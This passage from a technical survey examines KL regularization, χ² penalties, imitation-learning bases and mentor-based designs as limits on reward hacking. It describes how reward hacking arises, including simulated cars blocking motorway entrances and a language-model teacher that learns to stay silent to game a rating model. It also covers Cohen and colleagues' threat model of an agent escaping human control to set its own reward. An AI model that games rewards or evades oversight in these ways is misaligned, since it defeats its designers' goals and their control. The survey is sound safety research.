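Both limits weaken as tasks get longer. If the reward at each step can vary by 1, the total over 100 steps can vary by 100, and the first limit becomes exp(100 / β). The KL divergence also accumulates, because it includes a term for every step.

Suppose the delivery robot follows a canal and drifts left or right with equal probability at each of 100 steps. Making it drift right 72 percent of the time gives a KL divergence from the base distribution of only 0.1 nats per step, but 10 nats over the trip. Under the base distribution, the robot drifted right at least 72 times on about six trips in a million. It now does so on more than half of its trips, and could end up in the water if the canal is on its right.

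The same problem arises with language models. A change of 0.01 nats per token is roughly a shift from 50–50 odds to 57–43, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats. An engineer could instead limit the total change over the whole task, but a tight limit spread over thousands of steps may leave too little room for useful improvement.

### Close to what?

Both limits are relative to the base policy. If that policy injures someone on one trip in twenty, a robot that follows it exactly will injure people just as often.

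This is a particular weakness of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which uses a uniform base distribution. Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) call this base "uninformative" in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*. Random actions can be unsafe. For example, a robot arm that sets its motors at random is dangerous to stand near. In long tasks random behaviour often does little harm, but only because it rarely achieves anything.

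Suppose an agent has ten actions at each step and a useful plan needs 20 particular actions in a row. If the base distribution is uniform, carrying out that plan every time requires a KL divergence from the base of 20 × ln 10, or about 46 nats. A harmful plan of the same length requires the same divergence, so any limit that permits the useful plan also permits the harmful one.

An informative base can separate the useful plan from the harmful one. If skilled people follow the useful plan one time in ten, a policy that always follows it diverges from the base by only 2.3 nats. If they would follow the harmful plan once in 10^20 attempts, a limit of 2.3 nats keeps its probability below 7 percent. That is still high for something people almost never do, and it assumes that the base gives the harmful plan such a low probability, which a learned imitation may not.

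### A penalty that grows faster

KL regularization puts only a weak limit on the ratio between a policy's probabilities and the base's. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, the measure in Bakshi and Bose's stopping rule. Let w again be an option's new probability divided by its original one. The new objective subtracts β × (KL + χ²/2) from the expected reward. At its optimum,

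reward = β × (w + ln w) + constant

With the KL penalty alone, the right side would be β ln w plus a constant, and w would grow exponentially with the reward. Here w grows roughly in proportion to the reward once it is large. Since w averages 1 under the base, some option must have w ≤ 1. Comparing any other option with that one gives

w ≤ 1 + Δ / β

The three-plan example, in which the exploit has a base probability of 0.01 percent, shows how much this helps.

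| β | Exploit, KL only | Exploit, KL and χ² | Limit on w, KL and χ² | Expected true value, KL and χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.08% | 10 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 0.8% | 91 | 2.90 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 7% | 901 | 2.08 |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 70% | 9,001 | −6.09 |

With the KL penalty alone, no temperature gives an expected true value above 1.4. With the combined penalty, the expected true value reaches 2.90, because the agent can choose the good plan almost every time before the exploit becomes likely. But with this penalty too, the agent becomes a reward maximizer as β approaches zero, and the penalty would help much less if the exploit were common. A tenfold increase in probability is harmless for an event with a base probability of 0.01 percent, but not for one with a base probability of 5 percent.

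Huang and colleagues designed the combined penalty for learning from a fixed set of comparisons between the base model's outputs. A reward model fitted to such data may be badly wrong about outputs that the base rarely produces. In their example, a good action and a bad action each have a base probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. There is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrongly which one is good. A third action is reliably mediocre, and a fourth, which the base takes about half the time, is worthless. For n = 1,000 and β = 0.03, the KL-regularized policy takes the bad action almost every time after a wrong guess. The policy with the combined penalty takes it 0.8 percent of the time and nearly always picks the mediocre action. Raising β makes the KL-regularized policy safer but moves it back towards the worthless action.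 In a more elaborate example, the KL penalty fails at every β.

Their main theorem compares the learned policy with any rival policy. With a suitable β, the learned policy's true reward falls short of the rival's by at most an amount proportional to

√((1 + χ²) / n)

where χ² measures how far the rival is from the base. The learner therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, including the base itself. Comparable guarantees for KL-regularized methods depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, which may be covered hardly at all.

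The theorem assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy and that the comparisons reflect the true reward apart from random noise, so it covers mistakes due to too little data. If all the labellers prefer confident falsehoods, those falsehoods also score higher under the theorem's "true reward". Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee if people's preferences don't fit a single reward function.

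They tested the method on summarizing online posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's ideal solution is the KL-regularized posterior. At DPO's usual settings, β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the two methods won 56.5 and 55.8 percent of comparisons against a baseline. After four passes, the new method won 48.0 percent and DPO won 38.0 percent. At β = 0.005, DPO won 14.7 percent after one pass and 0.5 percent after four, while the new method stayed above 50 percent. The stronger penalty mainly made training less sensitive to bad settings and did little for a run that was already well tuned.

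### Regularizing where the agent goes

In tasks with many steps, a designer can compare policies by the actions they take in each state or by the states they reach. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* for comparing the states. They use each policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

Their theorem starts from the correlation ρ between the proxy reward and the true reward under the base policy. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base, they show that

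true gain ≥ (1 / ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, much as Bakshi and Bose did for a planner's weights.

In the three-plan example, ρ is 0.95, so a designer who checked ordinary behaviour would think the proxy was excellent. Always choosing the good plan gives a χ² of 9, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 1.29; the actual gain is 1.80. Always choosing the exploit gives a χ² of 9,999, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 11.6, close to the actual loss of 11.2. The two policies differ much more in χ² divergence than in KL divergence, which is 2.3 nats for the good plan and 9.2 nats for the exploit.

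Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of divergences, a penalty on action choices averaged over the states an agent visits cannot provide such a guarantee. In their proof, an agent occasionally leaves a good state for a bad one and cannot return. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving at each step, and its rewards count over roughly the next 1,000 steps. Doubling the chance of leaving changes its action choices by only 0.0004 nats per step but cuts its time in the good state by a third.

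They tested both kinds of penalty in five settings:

- In a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drove among human drivers. The proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the motorway entrances so that traffic already on the road could move fast.
- A pandemic simulator let the agent set lockdown rules. The proxy left out the political cost.
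- In a diabetes simulator, the agent gave insulin to patients. The proxy put saving money on insulin ahead of their health.
- A language model learned from a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes. The proxy also paid it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appeared watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better. For the language model, the two kinds of penalty coincide.

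| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The diabetes result shows the difference most clearly. An agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base distribution in its actions, but its patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the states the agent reached prevented this. A KL penalty on states and actions did almost as well, at −48.9, so the choice of what to penalize mattered more here than the choice of divergence.

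These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer without access to the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, although the χ² and state-based penalties did well over a wider range of strengths. The method also has to estimate how often the agent visits each state. It does this by training a second network to distinguish the agent's experience from the base policy's, and errors in that network weaken the protection. In some environments the guarantee isn't useful, because no policy makes the right side of the inequality positive even though a better policy exists.

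Switching from actions to states doesn't help with a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because the state is just the prompt. Even when each token counts as an action, the two KL divergences are equal, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They differ for agents that use tools or hold conversations, where the same action can lead to different outcomes.

### An adversary with a limited budget

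The most favourable result for KL regularization treats errors in the reward as moves by an opponent. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the posterior policy is the best response to an adversary who may alter the reward within certain limits. Let the overrating of an option be its proxy reward minus its true value. The adversary may choose any overratings for which

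Σ base(x) × exp(overrating(x) / β) ≤ 1

For every true reward in this set, a policy's expected true value is at least its expected proxy reward minus β × KL(policy, base). This follows from the identity in the single-choice case. If we treat the overrating as a reward, a policy's KL-regularized score is at most β times the logarithm of the sum above, and that logarithm is zero or less. A policy's KL-regularized score on the proxy reward is therefore a worst-case guarantee on its true value, and the posterior is the policy with the highest guarantee.

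The adversary does the most damage by subtracting β ln(policy(x) / base(x)) from each option's reward. Against the delivery robot at β = 1, it lowers the lawn's reward from 0 to −1.51 and raises the pavement's from −2 to −1.51, so the robot has no reason to prefer either route. With several steps, the same limit applies in every state, so the adversary must balance reductions for some actions with increases for others.

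Few real errors in learned rewards fit within this limit. The learned reward must not overrate options on average under the base distribution, and it can never overrate an option with base probability p by more than β ln(1 / p). At β = 0.04, a text with a base probability of one in a million can be overrated by at most 0.55. If a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, mistakenly accepting that text is an error of 1, well over the limit. Reward hacking typically involves large overratings of outputs that are rare under the base distribution.

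For errors outside the set, the same algebra gives a weaker guarantee, reduced by β times the logarithm of the sum. In the three-plan example, the exploit is overrated by 20 and the other plans by zero. At β = 5, the reduction is only 0.03, so the agent's true value is at least 1.22, slightly above the base's 1.20. At β = 1, the guarantee falls to −8.9, which is almost useless. For the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, the sum is infinite, so there is no guarantee at any temperature.

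An earlier version of the result concerns maximum entropy reinforcement learning. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proved that this method solves a worst-case problem for a certain class of rewards. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, described that class as the reward functions that are not too much smaller than the original, and extended the analysis to changes in the environment. Their set excludes the original reward, because the entropy bonus raises the objective above the reward the agent collects, so the objective cannot be a lower bound on that reward. Brekelmans and colleagues bring the original reward into the set by replacing the bonus with a KL penalty for departing from a uniform base distribution. The policy stays the same, and a higher temperature makes the set larger.

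Eysenbach and Levine also trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in its way. An agent trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got around the barrier, while an ordinary agent always used one route and almost always hit the barrier. In a peg-insertion task, both kinds of agent coped when an adversary moved the hole slightly, but only the agent trained with the bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres. These benefits appeared only when the entropy bonus was large.

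Their test with altered rewards is less informative. They scored each agent on reward − ln policy, the worst case within the set, and only the maximum entropy agent did well. But the average of that score is the expected reward plus the entropy, which that agent was trained to maximize. The result confirms the algebra but does not show that the errors designers actually make belong to the set.

### Limits set by computation

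An agent may also stay near its base because its search is limited. If it draws N samples from the base and picks one by any rule, no option becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the base, so the KL divergence from the base is at most ln N. For best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring sample, the divergence is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N when no scores are tied.

Gao and colleagues selected from at most 60,000 samples, which gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats. A policy with that divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 77 percent, but selection from 60,000 samples cannot raise it above 6 percent. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore carry very different risks. Training has no such cap on how much it can raise an event's probability, because each update changes the distribution that supplies the next samples. Choosing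 the best of ten samples at each of 100 steps can also add up to a divergence of about 140 nats.

This protection disappears as faster computers let an agent draw more samples. Suppose an agent draws N samples from the base distribution over the three plans, weights each by exp(reward / β) with β = 0.5, and picks one according to those weights. With 100 samples, it uses the exploit about 1 percent of the time, because the exploit seldom appears among them. The figure rises to 10 percent with 1,000 samples, 63 percent with 10,000, and nearly 100 percent with 100,000, even though the reward, base distribution and temperature stay the same. An engineer who tested the agent on a slow machine would see it rarely use the exploit and wrongly conclude that it was cautious, when it had drawn too few samples to find the exploit often.

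The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer computes a new answer in each situation, as a chess program does when it searches possible moves. An amortized optimizer does most of the computation in advance, by training a network that maps situations straight to answers. Millidge and colleagues had earlier used the same distinction, which they called iterative and amortized inference, to classify reinforcement learning algorithms. Most planners are iterative, and most methods that learn a policy without a model of the world are amortized.

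Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to differ in safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do things unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends nearly entirely on its reward function. An amortized optimizer repeats and generalizes behaviour that earned reward in training, so its training data matter too, and more computation mostly helps it model those data better. Millidge argues that if unsafe behaviour is unlikely under the training data, better modelling should make the system safer, and the main danger is that the network generalizes wrongly.

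Control as inference complicates both halves of this argument. At a fixed positive temperature, extra search moves a direct optimizer closer to the posterior but not past it, so whether more computation is dangerous depends on what that posterior contains. Amortization does not protect against training on a wrong reward. The image generators and language models that exploited their reward models were amortized optimizers that had learned to produce the exploits directly.

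Many systems also combine the two. Millidge's example is AlphaGo, the Go program whose search starts from moves that a trained network suggests. He thinks a mostly amortized hybrid is the most likely design for advanced AI, though he is unsure. Bakshi and Bose's planner also started its search from a trained network, and the search still exploited the learned reward.

A network trained only to produce answers may also learn to search on its own. Millidge thinks this is hard within a single pass through today's networks, but easier when a model writes text and then reads it back. He describes step-by-step prompting as a very basic form of direct optimization. Reasoning models do much more of this, since they can propose, check and discard many ideas before they answer. How long they are allowed to think partly determines how far their final answer is from what the base model would have said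 immediately.

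## What if the base distribution is only a learned imitation?

If the base distribution is only a learned imitation of people, an agent can stay close to it and still do things those people would never do. The limits in the previous section are relative to the base, so they help only if the base makes harmful outcomes rare. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that even an ideal learner would not make them rare in unfamiliar situations, and that more training data would barely help.

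### Two small divergences and an infinite one

If two towns each lie within a mile of a third, they are at most two miles apart. KL divergences don't obey this rule, and Cohen and colleagues show it with a coin. Suppose the demonstrator (the person being imitated) has a coin that never lands heads. The imitator has learned this almost perfectly and gives heads a probability of 1 percent. The agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

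KL(demonstrator, imitator) = ln(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01

KL(agent, imitator) = 0

KL(agent, demonstrator) = ∞

The last divergence is infinite because the agent sometimes produces heads and the demonstrator never does.

Training an imitator to predict demonstrations minimizes the first of these divergences. This training penalizes the imitator heavily for ruling out something the demonstrator does, but hardly at all for allowing something the demonstrator never does. An agent rewarded for heads can exploit this by producing heads every time, since its divergence from the imitator would be only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

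### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that treats every computer program as a possible account of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Each additional bit of length halves a program's starting weight. The imitator then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights on the recorded actions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, formalizes the preference for simple explanations, and no computer can carry it out exactly. The description length of an event or a reward function is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it.

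Demonstrations cannot determine how the demonstrator would behave after an event that has never happened before. Any program that predicts the demonstrator well can be given an extra instruction that, after a certain new event, it should search for a policy whose expected reward exceeds a chosen target and follow it. This addition can be short because it doesn't have to contain the high-reward plan itself. It only has to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets the target, and include a fixed amount of code for the search.

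If the addition takes n bits, the modified program starts with at least 2^(−n) of the original's weight. Until the event occurs, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio. The same is true of every program the imitator considers. When the event first occurs, the modified programs therefore hold at least 2^(−n) of the total weight, and for any later sequence of actions

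ln(policy(actions) / base(actions)) ≤ n × ln 2

where "policy" is the reward-seeking policy and "base" is the imitator. Averaging the left side gives the KL divergence. By the agent's own predictions, then, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying within 0.69n nats of the imitator, however careful the demonstrator was. The inequality holds for every sequence and not just on average, so a quantilizer's cap on probability ratios doesn't exclude this policy either, unless the cap is below 2^n.

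Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of the code as small: a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. If the whole addition took 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, the divergence would be up to 693 nats. That is far too much for one short answer, but an agent allowed to diverge by 0.01 nats per token would have a total allowance of 693 nats after about 70,000 tokens, and it can leave the allowance unused by imitating the base until the event occurs. If divergence is penalized rather than limited, the penalty for the switch is at most 35 units of reward at β = 0.05. A policy that gets 0.1 more reward per step than the base makes up for this in about 350 steps.

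The theorem shows that a policy can earn high reward while staying close to the base distribution, but it doesn't show that such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue for the harm separately, by considering an agent that can secure the maximum reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. They find this situation fairly plausible. If earning the highest reward is harmless, the policy in the theorem is harmless too.

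More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, because the simplest ones have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, an agent that reaches step 2^40, about a trillion, has never done so before, yet describing this event takes little more than the number 40, and a new power of two comes up every time the agent's lifetime doubles. The paper's practical parallel is self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

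The same imitator may be safe if nobody optimizes on top of it. With n = 1,000, the theorem guarantees the modified programs only about one part in 10^301 of the weight, so an agent that sampled from the imitator might never act on them. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends pure imitation more broadly, arguing that a system that gained total control over humanity and accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would accept extinction.

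Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under this limit raises the probability only of actions with the highest expected reward, even if its base is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. In the three-plan example, a limit of 10 percentage points would let the agent move that much probability from the ordinary plan to the exploit.

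### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this weakness in a real language model by training an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, before any fine-tuning, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base distribution. Another model rated each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

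With the usual fixed penalty per token, the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned such a strategy. The researchers therefore built a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the agent's network.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating model scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. It used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little more, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent could not force complete silence, but it used almost its whole budget moving in that direction.

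In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85 percent. Doubling the length of the conversations without raising the total budget halved the divergence available per token, but empty replies remained about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues advise engineers to monitor the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

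They also suspect that the agent diverged more from human behaviour than from Mixtral. If an agent always behaves in some way and its divergence from the base distribution is at most 10 nats, the base distribution must assign that behaviour a probability of at least e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a guess, since nobody can measure the distribution that produced Mixtral's training text, and the 10-nat agent was silent only some of the time.

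The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an agent can, with little KL divergence, steer an imitator into a simple behaviour that its demonstrators would rarely show. It does not confirm that reward-seeking is simple in general, because silence is easy to describe for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The theorem also cannot account for the result, because 20 nats is only about 29 bits, surely too few for a program that searches for good policies. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the exact failure they predict.

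### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, they propose an imitator that doesn't average over its hypotheses. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that keeps a set of leading models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

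Suppose one model of the delivery robot's demonstrator assigns a 10 percent probability to crossing the lawn, and an equally credible model assigns zero. An imitator that averaged the two would cross the lawn on 5 percent of trips. The pessimistic imitator takes the pavement on 90 percent of trips, never crosses the lawn, and asks for help on the remaining 10 percent.

In an average, a far-fetched program can add probability to a harmful action. When the imitator takes the minimum, such a program can only remove probability. If the set contains the true model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, and therefore

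KL(agent, pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent, demonstrator)

Any limit on the first divergence also limits the second. An agent with a finite budget cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

A parameter α controls the size of the set. A model is in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it admits more models, which disagree more often and cause more requests for help.

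Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests for help become rarer over time. In their toy example, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the human agent. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,300 called for a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs. The proven limit is much weaker. It applies to the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps. If all the models start out equally likely, the limit is about 10^50, which is uninformative here because the sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of this length.

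The guarantee also requires the true model to be among those the imitator considers, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that any model of a real person will be somewhat wrong. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the method with a large neural network. An ensemble of networks might be a first step, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse using one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

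*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a practical rule of this kind for several generative models. The algorithm picks one of the models at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all their probabilities. After a fixed number of rejections, it abstains. With s = 1, the algorithm never accepts an output to which any model assigns zero probability.

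Readers of the paper disagreed about how much such caution would limit an AI. In a LessWrong thread with the same title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another doubted that imitation is more limited than reward, because where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. A third replied that people could sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if the steps made no sense as things they might do. The paper accepts some of this limitation, aiming for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best performance possible.

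### When the base is too confident

A learned base distribution can also be too restrictive. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated robots that learned from a reward while a KL penalty kept their policies close to a network trained on expert demonstrations. For each situation, the network produced an average action and a variance. The variance collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations, so the network allowed the least variation where it had no data.

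For such policies, the KL divergence includes the term

(difference between the average actions)² / (2 × base variance)

If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The penalty then pushes the robot to copy what may be a poor guess, and the training updates can become too large for stable learning. To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the base's average actions, which achieved 60 percent of the best performance, and changed only its variance. Lower variances made the penalty and the gradients explode, and the robots learned more slowly or not at all.

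Rewarding randomness in the base, combining several networks and setting a minimum variance all failed to solve the problem. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data, solved it. In one test, a simulated hand had to open a door. Every version of the base used the same average actions, which on their own succeeded about 80 percent of the time. After training, the hand succeeded nearly every time with the Gaussian process's variance, but its success rate never exceeded about 20 percent with the variances from neural networks.

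This solution conflicts with the pessimistic imitator. A Gaussian process gives the agent more freedom in unfamiliar situations, which helped here because the reward correctly described the task. Cohen and colleagues want the agent to have the least freedom there, because an error in the reward is most dangerous where nobody has checked the reward. A base that accurately represents its uncertainty therefore improves learning but does not make a wrong reward safer.

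### Yielding to a mentor

Uncertainty about new events can also make a reward maximizer cautious. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large loss, −L, is possible. It cannot rule out programs that predict this loss forever after some new event, just as the imitator could not rule out reward-seeking. Because the agent has learned to expect high rewards, trying something new could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it a lot. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below.

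Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, when acting on its own, never causes an event with description length n before a mentor has done so, provided that L is at least a constant times 2^n. Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the L required. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, while handing over control less and less often. Their design is not computable, and it blocks beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the restriction, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for worlds where some errors are permanent. The algorithm's lost reward and its requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps,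 partly because the agent applies what it learns in one state to similar ones.

Any real system would only approximate these ideal predictors, and Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines what happens to the guarantees. Training keeps the predictor accurate on average in the situations that the training policy visits, but a planner chooses its own situations and favours those where the predictor is too optimistic. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the predictor's training error is η bits, a plan's predicted value is wrong by at most

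δ + √(0.35 × c × η)

where δ is the probability that the plan reaches a situation it visits more than c times as often as the training policy did. With η = 0.001 and c = 100, the second term is 0.19. For a plan that depends on doing something new, however, δ can be close to 1, and the limit is then useless. Suwandi also shows that an approximate agent can agree with the ideal one about when to call the mentor and still fail to avoid the same harmful event in a particular environment.
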